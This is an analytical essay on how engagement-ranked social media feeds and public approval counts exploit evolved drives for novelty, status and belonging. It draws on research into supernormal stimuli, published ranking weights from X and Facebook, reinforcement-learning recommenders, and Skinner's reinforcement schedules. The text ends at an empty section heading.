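# Engagement-optimized feeds and social approval counts as automated search over human social drives

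## Evolved social drives and the feeds that act on them

A social media feed is a list of posts that software assembles for a user each time they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. By default, most large platforms now order posts with a ranking model instead of by time. The model learns from records of past behavior to predict how the user will respond to each available post, and it moves posts with the strongest predicted response toward the top. The responses it predicts are watching, clicking, liking, replying, sharing and returning, which are together called engagement. The apps also have notifications, public counts of likes and followers, and endless scrolling.

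People cared about news, rank and acceptance long before social media feeds existed. Biologists and psychologists treat these concerns as evolved drives, motives that natural selection shaped because they helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. Feeds act on all three, partly through designed features and partly through automated testing that tries options on many users and keeps what works.

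### Cues and supernormal stimuli

Animals cannot perceive their own fitness, roughly the number of descendants they will leave, so selection favors responses to cues they can perceive and that usually accompanied food, safety or mates where the species evolved. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), the biologist Niko Tinbergen reviewed experiments showing that a response may need very few such cues. A male stickleback guarding its territory attacks a crude dummy with a red underside far more fiercely than a realistic one without red. A robin attacks a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a whole stuffed young robin, whose breast is still brown. A female stickleback in the nest will lay her eggs if the experimenter removes the male and imitates his trembling touch with a glass rod.

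The cue here is a proxy, a measurable or felt stand-in for something else. Red stands in for a rival, and trembling stands in for a mate. Because the response depends only on the proxy, anything that reproduces the proxy will trigger the response. A proxy weakness is an input that satisfies the proxy without providing what the proxy stood for. The glass rod is a nearly pure example.

Biologists call an artificial stimulus supernormal when it triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural stimulus does. Herring gull chicks, for example, beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, describes how Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and watched how the pecking changed. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that the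 chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip.

It is still unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks stretched. Ross-Smith tested this on lesser black-backed gulls and found little support for it. The chicks did choose food that was thin, red and striped like the rod, which suggests that the rod may resemble a worm more than a parent, but the experiments could not rule out that the effect is an accident of the chick's nervous system. Tinbergen and Perdeck found the effect by varying the models and comparing the responses, almost sixty years before anyone had a tested explanation.

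Exaggerating a natural stimulus does not always strengthen the response, and the gull data are less tidy than the textbook story. In Tinbergen's original figures for the color of the bill patch, which ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) returned to in *Tinbergen revisited*, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the natural red one. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, tried a long, thin bill on a related species and found that it did no better than the standard model. In the playback experiment of *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, barn swallows brought no extra food when they heard cuckoo begging calls, and the males brought less. Cuckoo begging is another stock example of exaggeration, supposedly irresistible to the birds that raise the chicks. The general idea does not predict which exaggeration will work on which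 animal, so that has to be found by trial.

Natural selection can produce lures that exploit an animal's drives through trial and error, without a designer. The hydromedusa *Olindias formosus*, a relative of the jellyfish, has fluorescent lures, and young rockfish went for them strongly and aggressively in the experiments of *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*. Other stimuli exploit a drive without benefiting anyone. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes aquatic insects whose eggs die because they lay them on roads and buildings, which reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do.

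It is unclear how far this applies to people. Tinbergen confined his claim to innate behavior and thought that learned responses depend on much richer situations. In one of his examples, male cichlid fish raised in isolation would court a silvery ball, while males with normal experience courted only live females. Human adults have a lifetime of experience with one another and should be harder to fool than a hatchling, but experience may not make them immune, because learning can also produce stronger responses to exaggerated stimuli. Ross-Smith describes "peak shift", in which an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most strongly to an exaggerated version of the rewarded one.

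### Novelty, status and belonging

Information helps animals find food and avoid danger, and they will seek it even when they can't use it. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two targets. One led to a symbol that revealed whether the coming drink would be large or small, and the other led to a symbol that revealed nothing. The choice had no effect on the drink, yet the monkeys came to prefer the informative target. For a foraging animal, novelty is a fairly good sign of useful information, but a feed can supply novelty all day whether or not the information is useful.

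In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that status takes two forms, dominance and prestige. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* describes and tests their account. Dominance is influence gained through fear, by threatening violence or withholding resources, and many social species have it. Prestige is influence that others freely grant to someone with skill or knowledge. Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was unique to humans, because humans depend so heavily on learning from each other. *The Big Man Mechanism* explains that learners defer to experts in return for access to their expertise. A 2026 review, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, finds good support for treating dominance and prestige as separate routes to rank, though it acknowledges that some researchers disagree.

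Prestige is more interesting than dominance for feeds because it rests on a guess about who is skilled. Beginners cannot easily judge skill, and one shortcut is to notice whom others watch. A follower count shows that attention as a number. The guess can be poor even offline. The study of naturally occurring groups found both prestige and dominance hierarchies, but neither tracked members' knowledge of the task. People can also pursue dominance online. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* gives the example of shaming an ideological opponent to gain rank, which needs no physical force and works well in front of an audience.

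*The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995), the standard source on belonging, argues that people have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. The evolutionary reasoning is that groups share food, care for children and watch for predators, and that a lone individual does badly when competing with a group for the same resources. The drive calls for frequent, pleasant contact with a few people, within stable bonds in which each cares about the other's welfare. Friendly exchanges with a changing set of strangers satisfy it poorly and appeal mainly as possible first steps toward lasting relationships. Baumeister and Leary also expected the drive to subside once a person has enough such relationships.

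Both conditions bear on a like from a stranger, which is pleasant but carries no bond and comes from a supply with no natural stopping point. The strict definition has since loosened, however. Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister Learys Seminal Paper*, introduces research that extends the need from close relationships to all kinds of social connection. On that wider view, light contact online might satisfy part of the need, so the definition alone does not show that a like is empty.

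In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, Leary proposed that self-esteem is the reading on an internal gauge, the sociometer, which tracks how much other people value their relationships with us. Praise and affection raise the reading, while criticism and rejection lower it. The sociometer is especially sensitive to drops, and it responds more to events that others know about than to private ones. Leary complained that psychologists had studied this gauge and neglected what it measures. The same worry applies to like counts, which are public, quick and exact. They affect the sociometer directly but may reveal little about whether anyone would help the user in practice.

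### The parts of a feed

The posts in a feed come from accounts the user follows, from strangers whose posts the system has picked out, and from advertisers. When the user opens the app, the system collects candidate posts, the ranking model scores them by a formula that combines several predicted responses, and the app displays the highest-scoring posts. More posts load as the user scrolls. The app records explicit signals, which the user gives on purpose, such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not Interested". It also records implicit signals, such as how long a video stayed on the screen before the user scrolled on, and these usually make up most of the record. These records train the next version of the model, so every session supplies data on what holds people's attention.

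Notifications alert users outside the app to a reply, a new follower or a post the system predicts will interest them. People who post see their likes, views and follower totals. Those who post for an audience, often for income, are called creators. They closely watch these numbers, which are their best evidence of what the ranking model will show to others.

Most of the money for these feeds comes from advertising. Platforms sell space between posts, so longer sessions hold more advertisements, which gives companies a financial reason to rank for engagement. They can rank this way without knowing the research on social drives, such as Baumeister and Leary's work on the need to belong.

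### When the parts appeared

Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006. Until then, users had mostly visited each other's profiles one at a time. Twitter opened to the public the same year with visible follower counts. Also in 2006, the designer Aza Raskin devised a form of infinite scroll, which loads new material before the reader reaches the end. Facebook added its Like button in February 2009. That June, Apple opened push notifications to outside developers, so any app could light up a locked iPhone. By the end of that year, the programmer Loren Brichter had given the Twitter app Tweetie pull-to-refresh, which lets users update a list by dragging it down.

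Learned ranking spread more slowly. In 2010 Facebook engineers described a fairly simple formula, EdgeRank, that weighed closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. By 2013 the company had moved to a machine-learned model with far more factors. YouTube began to favor watch time over clicks in 2012, the same year Facebook started placing advertisements in the News Feed. Twitter and Instagram switched from chronological to ranked feeds in 2016. The Chinese company ByteDance launched the short-video app Douyin that year and its international counterpart, TikTok, in 2017. Their feeds depend very little on whom the user follows. Instagram and YouTube had copied the format by 2021.

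The buttons, gestures and counters in this history are hand-designed lures, in the sense that a person built them expecting them to attract or hold people, whether or not that person thought of them as lures. The choice of which video to show a particular person at midnight comes from learned search, in which the system tries many options, measures the responses and keeps what scores well, with no theory of why it works. In practice the two mix. Engineers choose which responses the model should predict, and companies routinely test designed features on live users and keep the version with the better numbers. The difference between design and search might still matter a good deal, because a search can find lures that no designer has thought of, and it doesn't produce the explanation a designer could give.

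### When a drive is exploited

A platform exploits a social drive when it gets the response but fails to provide what the drive evolved to track, or fails to provide what the user says they want. The model case is the gull chick that pecks at a painted rod and gets no fish. A feed can engage a drive without exploiting it. A notification that a close friend has replied engages the need to belong and also provides some belonging. A good repair video from a skilled mechanic rewards the viewer's respect for prestige in the way Henrich and Gil-White describe.

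One half of that test can hold without the other. Novel readers spend hours on the affairs of invented characters, so their social curiosity tracks no real people, yet most would say they got what they wanted. It would be odd to call the novelist an exploiter like the jellyfish. Someone else may learn real news from a feed for three hours and wish they had stopped after one. The charge of exploitation is strongest where both halves hold, and weaker where a platform fails only by the standard of an ancestral environment that nobody wants to return to.

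Engagement data alone cannot show whether a social drive reached its object or whether users got what they wanted, because a click is logged the same way whether or not the user got anything from it. Researchers need to measure the object itself, such as friendships, skills or knowledge, to show that a drive missed it. They can show that users did not get what they wanted only by asking for their stated preferences, which are also imperfect evidence.

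## How a ranking system learns what holds attention

Most platforms keep the details of their ranking systems secret. Twitter, now X, published part of its system in March 2023 and has released much more since, so its feed is the easiest to trace from start to finish.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Each time a user requests the feed, the system first searches for candidate posts. Twitter said in 2023 that its For You feed drew about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions, and that on average half of the 1,500 came from accounts the user followed. To find the rest, the system looked at what the user's contacts had engaged with. It also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to users and posts so that similar ones lie close together.

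For each candidate, the ranking model then estimated the probabilities of ten responses, and a formula turned these into a score. The model was a neural network with about 48 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The whole sequence ran about five billion times a day and usually took less than a second and a half.

Rules written by people apply before and after the scoring. Before scoring, X's current software removes posts including duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from muted or blocked accounts (X, 2026). After scoring, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from strangers keep 75%. The software can also explore by lifting one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, partly to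 find out how people respond.

The last steps are logging and retraining. The system logs each response with the post and the user's history, and this record becomes a training example. Training adjusts the parameters so that the predicted probabilities move closer to what people did. A post that was never shown leaves no record, so the system learns mostly about the kinds of posts it already shows.

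*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that accidentally filled one of these gaps. A short-video platform wanted its users to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. The platform assigned users to the campaign at random. Among those who got the reminders, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When the campaign showed them more, they watched it, and the recommender learned from their responses and kept serving related videos. The randomized comparison establishes the rise in use, but the explanation is an inference from the platform's logs. It is a good inference because use stayed higher after the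 boost stopped.

### The score

The usual score for a post is a weighted sum over the possible actions *a*:

score(user, post) = Σₐ w(a) × p(a | user, post)

The term p(a | user, post) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will take action *a* on this post, and w(a) is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that these are different kinds of quantity. Data can correct the probability because it is a forecast, but the weight is the platform's judgment of what the action is worth.

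An example with invented probabilities shows how much the weights matter. Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. Now give a like 0.5 and a reply 13.5:

- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425

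B now ranks first by a wide margin, although the posts, the user and the predictions haven't changed. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than three likes.

### The weights X has published

Twitter published the weights of 0.5 and 13.5 in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, said this was the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. He also noticed that the formula was missing from the code, because Twitter stored the weights separately so that it could change them often. Twitter soon changed them. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets in the first version, which CSMaP, a research center at New York University, discussed at the time, but only 13.5 in the revised list that Landian News reproduced.

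X released a rebuilt system in January 2026 but, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), didn't release the working weights until August 13. The table compares some of them with the 2023 weights, which PostEverywhere, a vendor of posting software, lists in full.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
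| Copying the link to share it | no weight | 20 |
| "Not Interested" | −74 (all negative feedback except reports) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a viewer will report or like the post, and the formula does not count past reports or likes. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At that rate, the report term usually subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

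The negative weights can still change the order of two posts with similar scores. Under the August weights, post A in the example scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If the model also predicts a 0.002 chance of a tap on "Not Interested" for B and no chance for A, B's score drops by 0.0864, which puts it below A's.

The 2026 formula also includes viewing time, an implicit signal. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed its apparent absence because he expected ranking by viewing time to promote trashy posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score. Taken at face value, 25 predicted seconds add as much as a 20% chance of a like.

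The weights have kept changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an outside reader summarizing a December 2026 release, reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "Not Interested" had reached −55.72 after three intermediate values.

Adding the terms together is a design choice that lets a high probability of one action make up for a low probability of another. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation, using posts about the 2024 US election, and looked for ways to shift exposure away from posts that link to low-credibility sites. Those posts draw relatively more retweets and fewer replies. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tested, about three quarters shifted exposure toward those posts instead. A rule that held back any post unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations worked much better than any set of weights. Because the users were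 simulated, this result is only suggestive about X.

Publishing the code has not made the ranking easy to understand. Narayanan pointed out about the 2023 release that a model learns the ranking from user data, and that Twitter could not release the data or the trained models without exposing its users. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann similarly considers the 2026 version less transparent than it looks because a learned model now controls the selection. Outsiders also cannot check whether the live site runs the published code, an objection readers quickly raised under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

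### Training, testing and choosing the metric

Three optimization loops run at once in a company like this, and people have a different role in each. The fastest is model training, which improves the predictions without changing the list of actions or their weights, and no person looks at individual cases.

A/B testing is slower. Engineers build a new version of the model, a rule or a button, give it to a random group of users, and compare that group with everyone else after days or weeks. People propose the versions, but they choose among them mostly by the metric. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to demote posts that users in surveys called "bad for the world". The demotion worked in tests, but people also opened Facebook less often, so the company approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

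Managers run the slowest loop by deciding which metrics count as improvement. Facebook made the best-known change of this kind in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions." He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook then had to translate the goal into point values. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. These points were multiplied by a factor that depended on how the two people were connected. The documents also showed that employees had worried about a decline in commenting and original posting during 2017, so users' well-being was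 probably not the only motive.

Facebook was using comments and reactions as a proxy for "meaningful," and its ranking system learned to favor posts that scored well on that proxy. Furious arguments draw many comments, and some publishers soon complained that the formula rewarded outrage. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found that misinformation and toxicity were unusually common in posts that drew the angry emoji. The company reduced that emoji's weight in steps, set it to zero in September 2020, and found that people used Facebook as much as before.

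Something similar happened at X on a smaller scale. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the response of X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, to a study of the feed in August 2026. Bier wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait, because people who replied in anger then got more of the same. X had therefore given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" the month before, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes shows a smaller increase. When the user and the author follow each other, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

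The episode also weakens Li and Gao's assumption that replies are thoughtful because they take effort to write, since angry people will make that effort too. The same weight applies to every reply, so the managers' loop often consists of finding what else a proxy counts and then adjusting the formula.

### Training within minutes

Older recommenders trained in batches. They collected a day or more of records before updating the model and deploying the new version, so their recommendations did not reflect what a user had done that morning. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster design by engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

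Monolith streams user actions as they happen. A program matches each action with the information the model used to make its prediction, and the training machines update the model from the pair straight away. The full model is far too large to copy every few minutes to the machines that serve users, but most of it consists of embeddings for individual users and items, and only a small share of these change in a short time. Monolith copies the changed embeddings every few minutes and the rest of the network, which changes slowly, during a quiet hour of the day.

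In a live test on an advertising model, continuous training beat batch training on each of seven days, improving AUC by about 14% to 18%. AUC measures how well a model's predictions separate events that happened from those that did not. In separate tests on public advertising data, shorter intervals between updates also gave better predictions. The engineers accepted some data loss to keep the model current. They saved backups only once a day and estimated that a service with 15 million daily users would lose one day of feedback from 15,000 of them every ten days.

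People's interests change during an evening, and a model that learns within minutes can follow them. Outside audits have measured how quickly TikTok adapts to a new account.

### Optimizing for the next visit

The weighted sum scores each post by the immediate response it is likely to get, which can be shortsighted even from the platform's point of view. Suppose one video holds a user for 60 seconds, after which she closes the app, while another holds her for 30 seconds and leads her to watch three more videos for 30 seconds each. The second is better for the platform because it produces 120 seconds of viewing in total, but a model that predicts only immediate viewing time will rank the first higher.

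Reinforcement learning deals with this by training a system to maximize its return, the sum of present and later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, the short video in the example has a total reward of 30 + 27 + 24.3 + 21.9, or about 103, compared with 60 for the long one.

YouTube deployed such a system and described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019). It chose from millions of videos and had to learn from logs produced by earlier recommenders. Those logs were lopsided because a video the old system showed constantly had far more chances to earn rewards than one it rarely showed. The correction gives more weight to recorded choices that the new system would make more often than the old one did, and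 less weight to the others. It also accounts for users seeing several recommendations at once, a change that raised viewing time by 0.85% in a live experiment. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the lead researcher, Minmin Chen, had called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou optimized its feed directly for return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), by Cai, Liu and colleagues, describes a system rewarded for shortening the time until a user next opened the app. Kuaishou kept the models that predict individual actions, and the new system set the weights given to their predictions for each request, according to the user's situation. This automated part of the judgment that managers make on other platforms, though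 managers still chose the reward. Retention and daily use rose by fractions of a percent.

Such gains are small, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect them and keep the changes that produced them. Twenty changes that each add half a percent would together add about 10% if the gains all held up.

### Generative recommenders

The newest systems, called generative recommenders, borrow the design of language models. They predict what should come next in the sequence of things a user has watched, liked and skipped, the way a language model predicts the next word in a text. The name is slightly misleading, because they generate the identifiers of existing posts, not the posts themselves.

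Meta's *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues, 2024) reported a model with 1.5 trillion parameters that improved the target metrics in live tests by 12.4%. It also found that quality rose predictably with training computation, as it does for language models.

Kuaishou went further in 2025 with OneRec, a single model that replaces the separate stages of gathering and ranking. OneRec gives each video a short code that runs from coarse to fine, so that similar videos have similar codes. It then generates the codes of the videos to show next. A second model, trained on recorded responses, scores these choices, and reinforcement learning makes OneRec more likely to choose videos that score highly. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that the system handled about a quarter of requests and raised time spent by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. It cost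 about a tenth as much to run as the old pipeline.

X's 2026 system is less radical. It still gathers candidates, predicts the probability of each action and adds up a weighted score. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, now makes the predictions. X adapted it from its own model Grok-1. It takes in the user's engagement history and scores each candidate separately. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer decide which facts about a post or a user should matter to the prediction, though they still set the weights and write the rules around it.

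### No variable for status or belonging

The published descriptions of these models don't define status, belonging or novelty as human drives. The closest things in Twitter's 2023 system were two tools for finding candidate posts. One predicted how likely two users were to engage with each other, and the other sorted people into 145,000 communities, each anchored by a cluster of influential accounts. The software computed both from past activity because they helped it predict more activity, though a sociologist might call them friendship and group membership. X's bonus for replies between people who follow each other is closer to an explicit notion of friendship. It is in the scoring formula, outside the model, and a person added it after the learned system caused problems.

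The model may still have learned something that works like a concept of status. If people respond differently to a post when admired accounts have praised it, a model that predicts their responses well has to reflect that pattern somewhere in its parameters. Finding out whether it does so in a recognizable form requires examining the trained network, not just the source code. Tinbergen and Perdeck could at least describe the red rod that attracted gull chicks, though they could not explain why it did, whereas a ranking model's parameters provide no comparable description of what the model has learned.

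This makes the result hard to correct. An engineer who wanted a feed to stop exploiting people's anxiety about social rank would have to change the weights, the rules or the training data, because there would be no line of code to delete. They would then have to run a test to learn what the change had done.

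## Endless scrolling, pull-to-refresh and unpredictable rewards

A ranking model puts posts in order. The user scrolls or swipes to reach the next post and, in many apps, pulls the list down to check for new ones. In 2016 Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, compared these gestures to playing a slot machine, because the user does something small and doesn't know what will come up. The comparison is now a standard popular explanation of why feeds are hard to stop using. It implies that a feed delivers rewards on the same kind of schedule as a slot machine, and that this schedule keeps people scrolling.

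### Where the gestures came from

Infinite scroll first appeared in a product in March 2006, when Microsoft released Windows Live Image Search, which later became part of Bing. Hugh Williams, Julie Farago and Nick Craswell had built and tested infinite scroll during 2005, and Microsoft applied for a patent three weeks before the release. People looking for a picture often scan dozens of thumbnails, and infinite scroll let them do this without having to go to a new page of results every few rows. The search still had a natural end, because people stopped when they found a picture.

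Aza Raskin said in 2019 that he had invented infinite scroll. His version dates from the same year as Microsoft's patent filing, but there is no evidence that it came first. He reasoned that a reader who reaches the bottom of a page has already shown an interest in more, so the software shouldn't make them ask for it. In 2018 he told the BBC that he felt guilty about infinite scroll, although he had not set out to addict anyone. He said that people keep scrolling when nothing gives them time to catch up with their impulses.

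Loren Brichter designed pull-to-refresh to save screen space. Most apps of the time put a refresh button in a corner of the toolbar, which he thought wasted the best spot on a small screen. In the first version of Tweetie, he put the button at the top of the list of tweets, where people expected new ones to appear. In the second version, he replaced the button with a pull gesture. He made two trial versions in one afternoon and adjusted the length of the pull until it felt right, without user testing. He told The Guardian in 2017 that he had never meant the gesture to be addictive, though he accepted the comparison with a slot machine.

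### What Ferster and Skinner found

The research behind the comparison is much older than the gestures. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, recorded hungry pigeons pecking a key for grain over tens of thousands of hours. A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Three of them matter here:

- A fixed-ratio schedule rewards a response after a set number of responses. On a fixed ratio of 100, every hundredth peck brings grain.
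- A variable-ratio schedule also counts responses, but the number required changes unpredictably around an average.
- A variable-interval schedule rewards the first response after an unpredictable length of time. Pecks before then earn nothing.

Ferster and Skinner varied the predictability of a bird's rewards while keeping the average number of pecks per reward at 360. When they switched the bird from a variable ratio to a fixed ratio, it began to pause after each reward, and in the last 70 minutes of the third session it pecked only 250 times. Returning it to the variable ratio got rid of the longer pauses. A second bird also paused much more on the fixed ratio. A likely reason is that a reward on a large fixed ratio signals that many unrewarded pecks will follow, whereas on a variable ratio the next peck might be rewarded.

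Textbooks more often compare variable-ratio with variable-interval schedules and report that ratio schedules produce faster responding. Ferster and Skinner tested this by wiring two boxes together, so that each reward earned by a bird on a variable ratio made one available to a bird on a variable interval. Both birds therefore got grain equally often. By the fourth session the ratio bird was averaging two to three pecks a second, and the interval bird less than one.

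The gap did not last. After 29 sessions, the ratio bird was pecking three times a second in runs of about 75, with pauses of one to two minutes between runs. Its overall rate was therefore between 0.5 and 0.9 pecks a second, compared with up to 0.75 for the interval bird. In a second pair, the ratio bird slowed so much that it failed to complete a run of 1,980 pecks in the last four hours of the session. The researchers had to put it back on an interval schedule before trying again, and eight sessions later the two birds were pecking at about the same overall rate. Ferster and Skinner warned that a bird will stop pecking altogether if the average ratio gets too high.

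The evidence on persistence is even less clear. Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, a teaching text, attributes gamblers' persistence to the variable-ratio schedule, which it calls "so resistant to extinction". Extinction is the decline of a response after the rewards stop. Ferster and Skinner described extinction after variable-ratio schedules as "fairly rapid". One bird made about 5,000 pecks at its old speed, stopped abruptly, and then pecked in bursts with longer and longer gaps. A bird trained on a variable interval made about 18,000 pecks while its rate gradually fell. The interval data came mainly from equipment failures, and the birds had different histories, so this comparison can't show which schedule produces more persistence. Even so, 5,000 unrewarded pecks is a lot, and the reason may be that an animal used to long gaps between rewards is slow to notice that they have ended.

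### Prediction errors

A common explanation of why unpredictable rewards hold attention uses the reward prediction error:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. After each experience the expectation moves part of the way toward what happened:

new V = V + αδ

The learning rate α sets how far it moves. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that the firing of many dopamine neurons in monkeys roughly tracked δ. The neurons fired more when a reward was better than expected and less when it was worse.

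Suppose a post worth seeing counts as 1, any other post counts as 0, and α is 0.5. The table shows two feeds over six posts, with values rounded to two decimals. Every post in the steady feed is worth seeing, while the mixed feed has posts worth seeing at irregular intervals.

| Post | Steady feed: r | V | δ | Mixed feed: r | V | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
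| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Prediction errors soon stop in the steady feed, even though every post is good, but they continue in the mixed feed because no single expectation can match both good and bad posts.

Half of the errors in the mixed feed are disappointments. Over a long run, the good and bad surprises roughly cancel, and V stays close to the average reward. The formula alone therefore doesn't predict more swiping for unpredictable rewards than for steady ones with the same average, although it is often taken as the whole explanation of compulsive scrolling. That explanation needs a further assumption, for example that pleasant surprises have more effect than disappointments, or that uncertainty itself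 increases motivation.

### Swiping and checking

These ideas apply to a feed if the swipe counts as the response and a post worth seeing as the reward. If each post has a probability p of being worth seeing and the user makes a swipes per minute, the expected number of rewards per minute is p × a, the relation that *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* gives for a variable-ratio schedule. With p at 0.1, ten swipes a minute bring one good post on average and twenty bring two. The user gets more rewards by swiping faster but not by waiting, so a long scroll does resemble a ratio schedule.

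Checking whether friends have posted is different because waiting makes each check more likely to succeed, as on a variable-interval schedule. Suppose that after the user has seen one good post, the next becomes available at a random time, an hour later on average. If the user checks at random moments, an average of *a* times an hour, the expected number of good posts per hour is *a* / (1 + *a*). Ten checks an hour yield 0.91 good posts and twenty yield 0.95, so the extra ten add only about 0.04 posts an hour.

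The same paper discusses the finding that habits form less easily on variable-ratio schedules than on variable-interval ones. If the same is true of people using phones, the habit of absent-mindedly checking one in a queue comes more from variable-interval rewards than from variable-ratio rewards like those of a slot machine.

Recommendation has also changed what a pull does. In Tweetie, a pull fetched whatever the user's chosen accounts had posted since the last pull, so pulling again straight away was usually pointless. A feed that draws on millions of strangers' posts always has something the user hasn't seen, so a second pull may work as well as the first. Rewards therefore depend less on how much time has passed and more on how many times the user pulls, a shift from an interval schedule toward a ratio schedule.

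Neither schedule fits exactly. A pigeon got about the same amount of grain each time, but the rewards in a feed vary in size, from a post that may raise a smile to news of a friend's wedding. The odds of a reward also change, because the ranking model updates its predictions as the user responds. Ferster and Skinner had a separate category, the adjusting schedule, for requirements that change with the animal's recent performance. A feed is arguably closer to that, except that the model changes which posts appear, not how many swipes a reward requires.

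### Whether anyone sets the spacing

*Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* explains that gambling operates on a random-ratio schedule, in which the number of plays between wins varies around a set average. On a slot machine, someone chose that average. The corresponding claim about feeds would be that a platform decides how far apart to place the good posts.

There is no public evidence that any platform does this. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and identity, found no direct evidence that recommenders implement a variable-ratio schedule, and it notes that proof would require design information the companies don't publish. The closest thing to an admission comes from Tinder, a dating app in which users swipe through profiles. According to *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Tinder cofounder Jonathan Badeen acknowledged that behaviorist research of this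 kind had inspired the app's algorithms, but this doesn't show that Tinder measured and adjusted the gaps between rewards.

If a feed only ranked posts, their predicted appeal would decline steadily as the user scrolled. Much of the irregularity in when appealing posts appear probably comes from the model's mistakes, from rules that break up runs of posts by one author, and from exploration. If so, the uneven spacing is a by-product of imperfect prediction, and a better model would make the feed less like a slot machine.

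A system trained to maximize later visits or total viewing, like the ones Kuaishou and YouTube have described, could learn to hold back a good post if doing so kept people on the platform longer. It would then have found a reward schedule through learned search. No platform has published evidence of this. An auditor looking for it would need the model's predictions for each post and the order in which the user saw the posts.

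### How far the comparison holds

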